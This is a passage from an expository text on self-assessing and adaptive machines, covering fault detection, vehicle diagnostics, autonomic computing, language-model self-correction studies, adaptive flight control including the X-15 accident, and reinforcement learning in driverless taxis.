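In these plants, people act on the assessment. Desborough and Miller found that a typical control engineer looked after 200 to 400 controllers and often did not examine one until an operator complained. Changing the gains solved only a small proportion of the problems. At one plant, a team measuring leaks of hydrocarbon gas tightened the packing around the stems of leaky valves. Weeks later, an operator noticed that a loop had become sluggish and was oscillating, and the control engineer had a technician loosen the packing again. The Harris index could have shown that this loop was performing badly, but not that the tightened packing was the cause.

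### Fault detection

A system can also look for a faulty part instead of a poor overall result. The usual method is to predict a sensor's reading from other measurements, compare the prediction with the actual reading, and raise an alarm if the difference, called a residual, is large.

If a car in top gear travels at 37.5 km/h for every 1,000 engine revolutions per minute, its speed at 2,400 revolutions per minute should be 90 km/h. If the speed sensor reads 70 km/h, the residual is 20 km/h. This exceeds an alarm threshold of 5 km/h, so the program reports a fault. A threshold of 1 km/h would cause false alarms whenever the tyres were a little worn, and a threshold of 30 km/h would miss this fault.

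The residual shows that the readings and the model do not match, but not which is wrong. The speed sensor or the engine sensor may have failed. Or the clutch may be slipping, in which case both sensors are right and the model is wrong because it treats the connection between engine and wheels as rigid. A further measurement, such as the speed of the undriven wheels, can help identify the fault. Difficulties like these slow the adoption of such methods in industry. Bauer, Auret and colleagues note in *Industrial PID control loop data repository and comparison of fault detection* that factories do not always use them widely, partly because a method has to be robust and run without human help.

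### What a car's diagnostics can judge

Ordinary cars have had fault detection for decades. California first required on-board diagnostics for light vehicles in 1991, according to DieselNet's *USA*, a guide to the American rules, and federal requirements now cover them too. The California Air Resources Board's regulation for cars from model year 2004 onwards requires an on-board computer to monitor the emission systems for the vehicle's actual life. When the computer detects a malfunction, it must switch on a warning light and store a code that identifies the fault.

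Much of a vehicle's self-diagnosis consists of two kinds of check, which the California Code of Regulations defines in its rules for heavy vehicles. A functional check tests whether a component responds properly to a command, for example whether the airflow changes after the computer commands a valve to open. A rationality check tests whether an input signal is accurate, for example by comparing road speed with engine speed. An older rule for cars in the Code of Federal Regulations counts a failure of either check, or of a test for a broken circuit, as a malfunction. It also requires the diagnostics to check some of their own instruments, by detecting when an oxygen sensor has deteriorated too far to be used for monitoring.

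A modern car can therefore assess some of its own performance. Its diagnostics can check whether a listed component works within written limits, even when the car is fifteen years old. They cannot check whether those limits are sensible, or identify a fault for which nobody wrote a routine. These emission checks also do not test whether the cruise control's gains suit a car that now tows a caravan, or whether the set speed suits a wet road.

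The car also does little with the result. The California rule requires it to warn the driver and keep a record, and a technician makes the repair.

### Software that acts on its own findings

Computer scientists have also tried to automate the technician's job. In *The Vision of Autonomic Computing* (2003), Jeffrey Kephart and David Chess of IBM argued that large computer systems were becoming too complicated for people to configure and repair by hand. They proposed that administrators state general objectives and leave the details to software called an autonomic manager. The manager repeats four steps: monitor, analyse, plan and execute. All four use a shared store of knowledge about the system.

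A company might want its website to answer requests within 200 milliseconds. The manager monitors the response times and finds they have averaged 350 milliseconds over the past ten minutes. Its analysis attributes this to a doubling of traffic, since no server has failed. It plans to start two more servers, executes the plan, and resumes monitoring to see whether response times fall.

Desborough and Miller describe people in factories going through a similar cycle, in which they notice a problem, work out its cause, act on it and review how well they handled it. In an autonomic system, software does this work, so the judgement leads to a change without anyone being called. The company still chose the 200 milliseconds. In the simplest versions, programmers also wrote the list of possible causes and the remedy for each, so the manager is itself a device in the sense used here, and what it controls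 is another system.

### Robots that reason about their own parts

Some robots carry out this cycle with an explicit description of themselves. An engineer writes an ontology, a formal vocabulary that describes the robot's components, what each does, which tasks depend on them and what alternatives exist. The robot consults it during a mission. *Sys-Self, Systems That Know What They Are (Doing)*, by Aguado, Rossi and Sanz (2023), reports work with such descriptions on an underwater robot, a mining robot and a mobile robot in a university.

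For example, an underwater robot with four thrusters might have an ontology that lists two ways to move forward. The robot can use both rear thrusters, or it can travel more slowly with one rear thruster and a side thruster to correct the heading. When a rear thruster stops responding, the monitoring program records it as failed. A reasoning program then works out that only the second arrangement still works and that the remaining battery charge will not last the whole route at the lower speed. The robot switches to the second arrangement and shortens its route. Nobody has to write a separate rule for each combination of failures, because the program can derive the response from the facts about the parts.

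The language an ontology is written in affects how the robot treats what it does not know. *A survey of ontology-enabled processes for dependable robot autonomy* (2024) compares two common choices. Prolog, a programming language based on logic, treats anything absent from the robot's store of facts as false, while the Web Ontology Language (OWL) treats it as unknown. If the store does not record that a thruster is blocked, a program in Prolog concludes that it is free, and one in OWL draws no conclusion. Neither program can represent "tangled in a fishing net" if the engineer never included that category, and recording new facts about the thrusters does not add it.

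Aguado and colleagues measured how their method affected the robots' performance, but they give no figures in their short paper. They report that OWL could not express everything they needed and worked poorly as the models grew, and that most such robots still lack a full account of their own design and mission. The case for these robots therefore rests more on how they work than on any measured gain in reliability. They show that a system with an entirely fixed ontology can monitor itself in some detail and rearrange itself in response.

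### Bickhard on errors a system can detect

In *Representational Content in Humans and Machines* (1993) and other works, the philosopher and psychologist Mark Bickhard argues that a system has representations of its own only if it can itself detect when they are wrong.

Bickhard starts from the premise that a representation must be capable of being false. On a common view, the number 87 in the cruise control represents the car's speed because the sensor makes it vary with that speed. Suppose the sensor is faulty and the car is doing 95. An engineer with a second speedometer can see that the 87 is wrong, but the controller cannot check the 87 against the actual speed, because the 87 is its only information about the speed. Since the controller cannot detect the error, Bickhard concludes that the number represents a speed to people who know what the sensor does, but not to the controller.

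Bickhard's alternative is based on anticipation. An animal that bites into something is prepared for certain results, such as the taste and texture of food. If it has bitten a pebble, those results don't occur. The animal can detect this just by comparing what it anticipated with what it received, without an outside view of the world.

One objection is that this makes representation too easy to achieve. A car can command a valve to open, predict that airflow will rise, and detect that the prediction was false when it doesn't. Few people would say this gives its diagnostics a point of view. Bickhard can reply that the error must also matter to the system that detects it. He connects representation with self-maintenance. An animal that keeps biting pebbles will starve, but nothing is at stake for the car when the airflow fails to rise.

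*Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence* (Rafiee and Sutton, 2026) separates the question of whether an agent can evaluate its own behaviour from the question of whether its criteria of success come from the agent or from outside. The car's diagnostics, the underwater robot and the autonomic manager can partly evaluate their own behaviour, but their criteria come from outside. If Bickhard is right that an animal's standards come from its need to stay alive, then an animal can evaluate its own behaviour by its own criteria.

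Other philosophers think Bickhard asks for too much. An animal may mistake a slow poison for food and die without detecting the mistake, yet it seems natural to say the animal was wrong. Ruth Millikan's theory of representation supports this judgment because it bases the standard of correctness on what a mechanism evolved to do, whether or not the animal finds out. Bickhard's defenders can answer that only errors of that general kind need to be detectable, and that the animal does detect some bad food. This reply lets them agree that the animal was wrong, but it weakens the test, since a system could pass while missing most of its actual mistakes.

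The narrower demand is still useful in engineering. Anyone who claims that a machine knows when it is wrong should be able to say which errors it detects and what it compares to detect them.

### Language models checking their own answers

Large language models, which produce text by predicting one piece at a time, are a harder case because they can write an assessment of their own work on request. Rafiee and Sutton assert that these models cannot evaluate their outputs without an external signal, because the models learned by imitating human text. Rafiee and Sutton make this claim as part of a philosophical argument and do not test it.

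In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023), Jie Huang and colleagues had models solve school mathematics problems, review their own answers for mistakes and then answer again. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 95.5 per cent to 91.5 after one review and 89.0 after two, because it changed more right answers to wrong ones than wrong answers to right ones. When the researchers used the correct answers to decide which solutions the model should revise, its accuracy rose to 97.5 per cent, so it could fix some of its mistakes once they had been identified. GPT-4 has since been superseded, and these results are weak evidence about present models, but comparing the two conditions is still a good way to test whether a model can find its own mistakes.

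Ken Tsui's *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) examined how well models find mistakes. Tsui planted an error in a model's partly written answer and let the model continue, then compared the result with what happened when the same error appeared in the user's message. If a model corrects the user's error but carries on from its own, it evidently has the knowledge to spot the mistake but fails to apply it. Tsui calls this a blind spot, and its rate averaged 64.5 per cent across 14 models. Adding "Wait" after the error reduced that rate by 89.3 per cent.

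The effect of "Wait" counts against the strong form of Rafiee and Sutton's claim. The word contains no information about whether the answer is right, so the model must have done the evaluation itself, although the prompt to evaluate came from outside it. Tsui suggests that the blind spot comes from training on human examples, which mostly show finished, correct answers and rarely show someone catching a mistake halfway through. Models trained by trial and error on whether their final answers were right had more opportunity to learn to go back. One limit of the experiment is that Tsui wrote the errors. A model may find its own mistakes harder to spot, because whatever led to a mistake may also make it look correct.

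In *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025), Zhihong Shao and colleagues at the Chinese company DeepSeek asked a model to write a mathematical proof and grade it in the same response. The model tended to declare its proof correct even when a separate model, trained as a verifier, easily found flaws. The researchers then changed the training to reward the model for grading itself accurately as well as for proving the theorem. A flawed proof now earned a higher reward if the model reported the flaws than if it called the proof correct, and the model learned to find and fix flaws before it finished. With a large amount of computing time for repeated attempts and checks, it scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition, a very hard mathematics exam for university students.

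That score reflects the whole procedure, including its many attempts, not just self-assessment. Still, training could improve the model's grading of its own proofs. The grading standard came from people, because the verifier had first learned from proofs that human experts had marked. Designers of agents that rewrite their own code mostly go further and leave the judging to external benchmarks.

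## How a controller can adjust its own settings

In the factories that Desborough and Miller surveyed, people had to act on an assessment before a controller changed. Control theorists have tried to automate this step since the 1950s. In *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning*, Annaswamy and Fradkov (2021) quote a 1957 definition of an adaptive control system as one that monitors its own performance and adjusts its parameters to improve it. Such a system usually has an inner loop that runs the ordinary controller and an outer loop that changes the controller's parameters while it runs.

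### A car with twice the mass

The 1,000 kg car from the earlier examples now tows a 1,000 kg caravan, and the cruise control keeps its gains of 600 and 100. To see the effect, put the control rule into the equation for the car's motion. On a steady slope, the speed error e then obeys

m·d²e/dt² + (b + kp)·de/dt + ki·e = 0

Its solutions are built from terms of the form exp(s·t), where s has to satisfy the characteristic equation:

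m·s² + (b + kp)·s + ki = 0

For the car alone, this is 1000s² + 650s + 100 = 0, with roots −0.25 and −0.4. Both are negative real numbers, so an error dies away without swinging back and forth. With the caravan, and ignoring its extra drag, the equation becomes 2000s² + 650s + 100 = 0, with roots of about −0.16 ± 0.15i. The real part is closer to zero, so errors die away more slowly, and the imaginary part makes the speed swing past its target.

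Engineers can restore the old roots by doubling every coefficient in the equation, which takes a kp of 1,250 and a ki of 200. The proportional gain must more than double because the drag has not doubled with the mass. The three cases compare as follows on the 4 per cent hill from the earlier example.

| | Car alone, gains 600 and 100 | With caravan, gains 600 and 100 | With caravan, gains 1,250 and 200 |
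|---|---|---|---|
| Largest speed shortfall | 0.45 m/s, after 3 s | 0.79 m/s, after 5 s | 0.45 m/s, after 3 s |
| Shortfall after 10 s | 0.17 m/s | 0.50 m/s | 0.17 m/s |
| Overshoot afterwards | None | 0.03 m/s | None |

The overshoot on the hill is tiny, but it is easier to notice when the driver raises the set speed by 10 km/h. The car alone then runs about 0.9 km/h past the new speed before settling, and the car with the caravan about 1.7 km/h. This would not endanger a driver, but the same problem could be dangerous in an aircraft whose dynamics change by a factor of ten or more during a flight.

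### Gain scheduling

The simplest remedy is a table of gains for different masses. Keeping the old roots at mass m requires kp = 0.65m − 50 and ki = 0.1m, so the designer can calculate the gains for 1,000, 1,500 and 2,000 kg before the car leaves the factory. A switch on the tow bar then selects a row. Engineers call this gain scheduling. Ford's traction control uses a more refined version, with a stored scheme that links gains to estimated friction.

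A schedule can work very well, and it responds as soon as the switch closes. But the controller doesn't check whether the selected gains improved control. The switch closes whether the caravan is empty or full, and if the designer made a mistake in the 2,000 kg row, it will remain for the life of the car.

Schedules also take work to build. Aircraft designers traditionally had to establish how an aeroplane behaves at many combinations of speed and altitude, then choose gains for each. Much of the early interest in controllers that could find their own gains came from the desire to avoid this work and the fear of choosing the wrong gains for aircraft that nobody had yet flown. *From self-tuning regulators to reinforcement learning and back again* (2019) lists changes in altitude, speed and flight configuration as those that aerospace engineers wanted controllers to compensate for automatically.

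### Model-reference adaptive control

In 1958 Whitaker and colleagues at MIT published a method for aircraft that gives the outer loop something to aim at. The designer writes down a reference model, a small set of equations for how the controlled system ought to respond to a command. The computer runs these equations alongside the real system and subtracts the model's output from the measured output. The outer loop uses this difference, e, to change a parameter θ of the controller:

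dθ/dt = −γ·e·∂e/∂θ

This is the MIT rule. The term ∂e/∂θ is how much the error would change if θ rose slightly. When the error is positive, the rule lowers θ if raising it would make the error larger, and raises θ if that would make the error smaller. The designer picks γ, which sets the speed of adjustment.

When a driver presses the cruise control's "resume" button after braking for a roundabout, the car should accelerate at a requested rate r, say 1 m/s². The controller commands the engine force needed to balance drag, plus an additional force of θ·r. The designer has set θ to 1,000, which is right for the car alone. The reference model is a car whose acceleration always equals r.

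With the caravan attached, the car accelerates at only 0.5 m/s², so e = −0.5. In general e = (θ/m − 1)·r, which makes ∂e/∂θ equal to r/m. The controller has no value for m, but the mass is positive and does not change on the journey, so the designer can absorb it into the speed of adjustment and write

dθ/dt = −g·e·r

With g = 200, θ initially rises by 100 per second. It reaches about 1,630 after ten seconds of acceleration and about 1,950 after thirty seconds spread over several uses of the button. The car now accelerates almost as the model does, even though nobody entered the weight of the caravan.

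Annaswamy and Fradkov explain that the rule can become unstable when there is enough lag between measuring the error and adjusting the parameter. In the example, θ closes the gap to its correct value at a rate of g·r²/m, or 0.1 per second. A designer who wants faster adjustment might raise g to 2,000, which brings the rate to 1 per second. If the acceleration readings arrive half a second late, the adjustment is stable only for rates below about 3.1 per second. It is therefore still stable when the driver asks for 1 m/s², but asking for 2 m/s² quadruples the rate to 4 per second, and θ swings up and down by ever larger amounts.

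In the 1960s theorists replaced the MIT rule with rules that came with a proof of stability. *Adaptive Control* (2024) credits Butchart and Shackcloth with the first such design and Parks with generalizing it, both in 1966. They used a method named after the Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov. For a simple system, suppose the error obeys

de/dt = −a·e + c·(θ − θ*)·φ

where θ* is the right value of the parameter, φ is a signal the controller can measure, and a and c are positive constants. Now define a single quantity that combines the error in the output and the error in the parameter:

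V = e²/2 + c·(θ − θ*)²/(2γ)

If the designer chooses the rule dθ/dt = −γ·e·φ, the terms containing θ* cancel and V changes at a rate of −a·e². V therefore never grows, so the output error and the parameter both stay bounded. The designer doesn't need to know θ* or the size of c, only the sign of c, and some more elaborate controllers can determine that sign themselves. Annaswamy and Fradkov remark that, in hindsight, the MIT rule considered only the output error and not the parameter.

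The proof shows that the output error will shrink, but not that θ will ever reach θ*. On a motorway at a steady speed, r is zero, so the error is zero whatever the value of θ, and θ does not change. The controller can find the right value only if the car accelerates and brakes often enough for a wrong value to produce an error.

### Self-tuning regulators

A self-tuning regulator first uses recent measurements to estimate the properties of the system it controls. It then computes its gains from that estimate, as an engineer would. Åström and Wittenmark coined the term "self-tuning" in 1973.

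For the car, the unknown property is the mass. Suppose three measurements on a level road, with drag already subtracted, give forces of 1,040, 580 and −410 N for accelerations of 0.5, 0.3 and −0.2 m/s². Dividing each force by its acceleration gives masses of 2,080, 1,933 and 2,050 kg. The method of least squares combines them, giving more weight to the larger accelerations:

m = (sum of force × acceleration) / (sum of acceleration²) = 776 / 0.38 ≈ 2,042 kg

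The two formulas from the gain schedule then give kp ≈ 1,277 and ki ≈ 204, close to the ideal 1,250 and 200. The calculation repeats as new measurements come in, and older ones usually count for less, so the gains can follow a change such as the driver leaving the caravan at a campsite. (Theorists call this two-step method indirect adaptive control. As *Adaptive Control* points out, some self-tuning regulators skip the first step and estimate the gains directly, which puts them in the same family as the model-reference designs.)

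The mass estimate is wrong on hills because the equation has no term for the slope of the road. On a 4 per cent climb, the car and caravan need an extra 784 N, so accelerating at 0.5 m/s² takes 1,784 N instead of 1,000. The formula then gives a mass of 3,568 kg instead of 2,000, and a kp of about 2,270. The designer can add the slope as a second unknown, but then also has to account for headwind.

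Controlling well also conflicts with learning. A cruise control that holds its speed perfectly produces no accelerations from which to estimate the car's mass. The Soviet engineer Feldbaum described this problem in 1960 and called it dual control. The best command has one component that probes the system to learn about it and another that is cautious because the estimate may be wrong. In a car, probing would mean opening and closing the throttle for no reason the passengers could see. Annaswamy and Fradkov call the right mixture of probing and caution the grand goal of the field, and note that machine learning researchers know the same problem as exploration and exploitation.

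Many factories avoid the conflict by tuning once. *From self-tuning regulators to reinforcement learning and back again* gives the automatic tuning of PID controllers as a successful example. An operator starts the procedure, a relay briefly takes over the feedback and makes the process oscillate, and a program computes the gains from the oscillation. The gains then stay fixed until someone requests another tuning.

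### Ashby's homeostat

All of these methods rely on the designer's equations to decide which way a parameter should move. The English psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby had already built a machine, the homeostat, that needed no such equations. He completed it in March 1948, using four control units from Royal Air Force bombers. Each unit had a pivoted magnet on top. The magnet's position set an electric current, which flowed to the other units and pushed their magnets to one side or the other. With some settings of these connections, all four magnets returned to the centre after a nudge, but with others they swung to the end of their travel and stayed there.

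Around that inner loop, each unit had an outer loop, a stepping switch with 25 positions. Each position gave the connections different strengths and directions, which Ashby had chosen at random. The switch did nothing while the unit's magnet stayed near the centre. When the magnet moved outside its limits, the switch stepped from position to position until the magnet came back and stayed within them. Ashby called a system of this kind ultrastable.

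He then reversed a connection, so that a current that used to pull a magnet back now pushed it further away. The switches began to step, and after some searching the four magnets settled again. When he joined two magnets so that they had to move together, the machine found settings that worked for that too. It had no equation for either change. This showed that a machine can recover from a disturbance that nobody has described to it, provided that one of its possible combinations of settings works.

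Finding a stable combination of settings can take a long time. Four switches with 25 positions each have 390,625 combinations. The search time depends on what share of these are stable, and that share tends to shrink as a machine grows. As a rough illustration, suppose each unit has an even chance of landing on a suitable setting and all of them have to be right at once. Four units then need 16 trials on average, which takes less than a minute at three seconds a trial. Twenty units need about a million trials, or 36 days, and forty would need more than 100,000 years.

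If each of the twenty units could settle separately and keep its setting, about forty trials, or two minutes, would be enough. Ashby therefore argued that large adaptive systems, including brains, must consist of parts that are largely independent much of the time. The homeostat also kept no record of earlier solutions, so if Ashby restored the original connection, the search could start over. The MIT rule avoids most of this wasted searching because it uses the sign of the error to choose which way to adjust the setting. But it relies on a model to determine that direction, and the model can be wrong.

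### The MH-96 and the X-15

The X-15 was an American rocket plane that flew from 1959 to 1968 and reached more than six times the speed of sound. At the top of a high flight, its control surfaces had almost no air to work against, but they became effective again within seconds on the way down. One of the three aircraft carried an adaptive controller, Honeywell's MH-96.

NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971) describes how the MH-96 worked. The pilot's stick commanded a rate of rotation, and a reference model turned this command into the response the designers wanted, with a lag of half a second in pitch and a third of a second in roll. The controller multiplied the difference between the model's rate and the measured rate by a gain. A high gain made the aircraft follow the model closely, but too high a gain would make it unstable. The outer loop therefore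 raised the gain until the control surfaces began to tremble at a characteristic frequency, and lowered it when the trembling exceeded a preset level. The homeostat also reacted when a variable crossed a limit, but the MH-96 differed in having one gain to adjust for each axis, and its designers had decided in advance which way to move it.

Over 65 flights, the system did much of what its designers had hoped. They had not needed accurate knowledge of the aircraft's aerodynamics to design it. For most phases of flight, pilots rated it about the same as the fixed-gain controllers on the other two aircraft. They rated it better in thin air, especially during re-entry, when it damped out oscillations earlier.

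NASA's engineers also found that the gain was not at its ideal value most of the time. The outer loop treated trembling as a sign of approaching instability, but stick movements, turbulence and electrical noise could produce a similar signal, which lowered the gain when it should have stayed high. Slack in the mechanical linkage hid the trembling at first, so the gain stayed too high as the aircraft came back into dense air. On two flights, the pilot's commands drove the electronics to their limits and masked the frequencies that the outer loop measured. The gain rose further, and the pilot briefly lost control in roll.

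On 15 November 1967 Major Michael Adams took the aircraft to 266,000 feet, about 81 km. *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*, a later NASA review by Barshi, Statler and Orr, gives the timeline. One minute after launch, the motor of an experimental probe began to arc and disturbed the aircraft's electrical system for almost three minutes. The aircraft drifted off its heading. Ground control told Adams that he was in "real good shape", and 36 seconds later he reported a spin. He came out of the spin into an inverted dive. Seven seconds after that, the MH-96 began to oscillate, driving the control surfaces back and forth between their limits as fast as they could move. The aircraft broke up 17 seconds later, and Adams died.

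Barshi and colleagues conclude that the loads from this oscillation destroyed the aircraft. They trace the start of the accident to the probe, which nobody had tested for such conditions before installing it, rather than to the adaptive controller. They argue that the flight would very likely have been recoverable if ground control had called it off at the first clear signs of malfunction. Adams probably misread an instrument that had two modes. He also left the MH-96 on when he took direct control of the small rockets that steered the aircraft in thin air, and switching the controller off would probably have prevented the oscillation. So the controller's part came late but was decisive, because it took away the chance of recovery that Adams had gained by getting out of the spin.

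In *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky simulated the accident with a software version of the MH-96, cutting the effectiveness of one control surface by 80 per cent at the time of the electrical fault. The simulated aircraft drifted off its heading, fell into a spin and developed the oscillation. They then replaced the MH-96 with a modern adaptive controller, which recovered from the same failure. Among other changes, the modern controller subtracts the part of the error caused by an actuator reaching its limit and adapts only to the rest.

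They assumed the 80 per cent, and their simulated aircraft never came out of its spin, although the real one did. They also tested the new controller on a type of failure that its own equations include. Their claim that modern controllers would have flown all 200 X-15 flights safely therefore goes well beyond what one simulated failure can support. The remedy is still relevant because it deals with saturated actuators, which NASA's engineers had already identified as the point where the MH-96 went wrong. Dennehy, Orr and colleagues (2014), in *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident*, call the accident the only one in aerospace flight to have killed the crew of a vehicle with adaptive flight control.

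### The Rohrs counterexamples

By the end of the 1970s, theorists had full proofs that several adaptive schemes were stable, something the MH-96 had never had. Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1983) then showed, in *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, that schemes with proofs could also fail, even on systems that seem harmless.

The proofs assumed that the designer knew the general form of the controlled system and that only its parameters were unknown. In the main example, the designer takes the system to be a simple lag, which engineers write as 2/(s + 1). The actual system is

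2/(s + 1) × 229/(s² + 30s + 229)

The additional factor represents a fast effect that the designer left out, such as the response of a valve. For a signal that swings about once every six seconds, it reduces the response by less than half a per cent. At about two and a half swings a second (16.1 radians per second), it cuts the response by more than half and delays it considerably.

The system the designer assumed would remain stable at any corrective feedback gain, but the actual system is stable only if the gain stays below about 17. The gain starts at 0.65, and the adaptation rule does not include that limit.

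Rohrs and colleagues first fed the system a command that oscillated at 16.1 radians per second. At that frequency the controlled system lags by half a cycle, so each correction arrives with the wrong sign and adds to the error. The parameters grew steadily until the system became unstable. With a command at 8 radians per second, where the lag is smaller, they saw no instability.

Even if a designer keeps certain frequencies out of the commands, disturbances from the surroundings can still contain them. In the next simulation, the command was constant, and a small disturbance at the supposedly safe 8 radians per second entered the measured output. The output seemed to settle into a mild wobble, but the feedback gain slowly rose until the system became unstable. This happened because the adaptation rule multiplies the error by measured signals and adds up the products. An ordinary error is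 sometimes positive and sometimes negative, so its products tend to cancel. But the wobble appears in both the error and the measured signal, and a wobble multiplied by itself is never negative, so its contributions keep adding up.

The same reasoning explains why a smaller disturbance only postpones the failure. The time to instability varies with the inverse square of the disturbance that remains in the output, so halving that disturbance quadruples the wait. Even a constant disturbance was enough to cause instability. Anyone who watched only the output would have had little warning, because the controller appeared to work well until shortly before it failed.

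Rohrs and colleagues concluded that engineers could not use the existing algorithms with confidence. Many specialists disagreed about how much followed from their results. When Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1985) published the journal version, an editor noted that the paper had provoked discussion for years and added a commentary by Åström. The simulations assume that the disturbance never stops and that nobody limits the parameters or switches off the adaptation. A sensible engineer would take both precautions, but the proofs did not require either, so the criticism was fair in that respect.

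### Remedies

Annaswamy and Fradkov sort the responses of the 1980s into two groups. Some keep the adaptation rule and require commands that vary enough to hold the parameters near their correct values, while others change the rule. The "resume" button example, in which θ rises from 1,000 to 2,000, illustrates the drawbacks of the common changes.

A dead zone stops the adaptation when the error is small enough to come from a disturbance alone. If the designer sets the threshold at 0.05 m/s², θ stops at 1,900 for a requested acceleration of 1 m/s², which leaves the car permanently a little too slow. Leakage continuously pulls the parameter back towards its factory value. With a pull of 1 per cent of the distance per second, θ settles at about 1,909. On a long stretch at constant speed, it slides back towards 1,000, so the controller gradually loses its adjustment for the caravan. Annaswamy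 and Fradkov compare such changes to regularization in machine learning, which also keeps parameters away from extreme values.

Projection keeps a parameter within a chosen range. In the main Rohrs example, a ceiling of 10 on the feedback gain would keep it below the dangerous value of 17. Matsutani, Annaswamy and colleagues use a smooth form of projection in *Trustable Autonomous Systems Using Adaptive Control* to prove robustness to unmodelled dynamics for linear systems in which sensors can measure every state. The designer still has to know that 10 is safe and 20 is not, which takes some knowledge of the dynamics that the model leaves out.

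With such precautions, adaptive control became ordinary engineering. A timeline by the IEEE Control Systems Society (2021) describes it as widely used in industry, with renewed interest in aerospace. Each precaution also takes away some of the freedom that adaptation was supposed to give the machine, because the designer again decides in advance what values the parameters may take.

### What the outer loop leaves unchanged

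The fixed cruise control lost the same amount of speed on every identical hill. With a self-tuning regulator, the car and caravan lose 0.79 m/s on the first hill and about 0.45 m/s on later ones, once the regulator has estimated the mass. This improvement through experience puts the car in Cariani's category of adaptive coordination.

The reference model stays as the designer wrote it, even when it is unsuitable. If the model specifies an acceleration of 1 m/s² but the engine at full throttle can accelerate the caravan at only 0.8 m/s², the error never disappears. The MIT rule keeps raising θ by 40 every second, although no value of θ could help. The controller has no way to detect that the target is out of reach and lower it.

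The list of adjustable parameters is also fixed. A self-tuning regulator that estimates mass but not slope will keep treating the effect of a climb as extra mass, however many hills the car climbs. More data will make the mass estimate more precise but won't remove this error.

The adaptation rule also stays the same, and no part of the car checks whether 200 was a good choice for g. An engineer could add a third loop that adjusts g, but somebody would have to choose that loop's rule and criterion too. One can write the whole adaptive controller as a larger fixed rule, with θ as one more stored number. But unlike the running total in the integral term, θ keeps its value after the hill ends, which helps the controller handle the next hill better.

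Finally, the controller's ontology is as fixed as that of the simplest cruise control. It has no category for a caravan, so when the driver unhitches the caravan and hitches it up again the following weekend, the controller has to raise θ from 1,000 to 2,000 at the same pace as before.

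## How behaviour is learned, and where the learning takes place

A self-tuning cruise control changes a few numbers in a formula that an engineer wrote. In reinforcement learning, the engineer instead supplies a learning rule and a reward, a number that rates each result, and the system learns by trial and error what to do in each situation.

### Learning from reward

Traction control can leave a car stuck in deep snow by removing the wheel spin it needs. Suppose a learning version has two actions, limiting slip or allowing it. It also distinguishes two situations, called states. The car is "stuck" if the driver is pressing the accelerator but the undriven wheels are not turning. Otherwise it is "moving". The program chooses an action once a second, and the reward is the number of metres the car then travels.

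For every action a in every state s, the program stores a value Q(s,a). This is an estimate of all the reward that will follow, with later rewards counting for less. After each action, the program corrects the estimate:

Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + α[r + γ·max Q(s′,a′) − Q(s,a)]

Here r is the reward, s′ is the next state, and max Q(s′,a′) is the highest value stored for any action in that state. The designer picks α, which sets the size of the correction, and γ, which sets how much later rewards count. Christopher Watkins introduced this method, called Q-learning, in 1989.

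Let α be 0.1 and γ be 0.9. The car leaves the factory with a value of 3 for limiting slip when stuck and 2 for allowing it, so the first time it gets stuck, the program limits slip. The car does not move, the reward is 0, and the next state is "stuck" again, where the best value is 3. The new value of limiting slip is

3 + 0.1 × [0 + 0.9 × 3 − 3] = 2.97

Each further failure takes off another 1 per cent. After 41 failures the value is just below 2, and the program allows slip for the first time. The wheels spin and the car creeps forward 1 metre. It is now in the "moving" state, where the best value is, say, 10. The value of allowing slip becomes

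2 + 0.1 × [1 + 0.9 × 10 − 2] = 2.8

This is higher than the value of limiting slip, so the next time the car is stuck, the program lets the wheels spin at once. Ordinary traction control would remove the wheel spin every time. (Many learning programs also choose an action at random now and then, which helps them find a better one sooner.)

The MIT rule needed a reference model of the right response and an equation for which way to adjust its parameter. Q-learning needs neither, and nobody had to write a rule telling a stuck car to spin its wheels. But Q-learning usually takes more trials, and the designer still chose the states, the actions and the reward. The program has no category for snow, so it will also spin the wheels when the car is stuck against a kerb. The reward depends only on metres travelled, so the program will not keep grip in reserve for steering unless the designer adds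 that to the reward.

A camera produces far too many different images for a table of values to list each one, so developers use a neural network. The network is a formula that computes values or actions directly from the image, using thousands to billions of numbers called weights, which training adjusts.

### The robotaxi's learning loop

Trial and error on public roads would endanger people, so developers usually train a policy and freeze it before use. If the manufacturer trained the snow program on a test track and sold the car with the learned table locked, the car would be a fixed device again, even though nobody wrote its rule.

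*Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), published by the driverless taxi company Waymo, describes two loops through which its driving software learns. In the inner loop, the software practises in a simulator and receives rewards or penalties for its actions. In the outer loop, a separate program called the Critic searches records of real journeys for poor driving. Waymo generates a better manoeuvre for each case, trains the software on these manoeuvres, and tests the result in the simulator, where the Critic checks the fix. Waymo installs the new version in its cars only after a safety review finds no unreasonable risk.

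Waymo's cars drive millions of miles a week, according to its *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), and other programs automatically label selected data. Riders and local communities also report problems. More people are involved in the release decision, with a steering committee and a safety board overseeing the process. Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* (2025) describes twelve acceptance criteria that the company applies before any safety-relevant software update.

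If a car braked too late at an awkward junction on Monday, it would brake too late again in the same traffic on Tuesday. The Critic may flag the incident that week, but the car's behaviour changes only with the next release, which also improves every other car in the fleet, including those that have never been near the junction. Waymo does not explicitly say that the onboard network stays fixed during a journey, but a car that retrained itself on the way would bypass the review. The large models that Waymo trains first are also too big to run in a car, so the company trains smaller ones to reproduce their behaviour and installs those.

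The policy may therefore change no more on the road than a cruise control's does. But the company and its fleet together form a learning loop, in which the cars supply the experience, the Critic evaluates it, and computers elsewhere change the weights. The evaluating loop in Cariani's scheme exists, but mostly outside the car.

Waymo argues that without a good Critic, the driving software could end up evaluating itself. But Waymo builds the driving software, the simulator and the Critic from the same underlying model, so all three could miss the same problems. Rider complaints and statistics on real crashes are a useful check because they do not come from that model.

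### Learned steering at comma.ai

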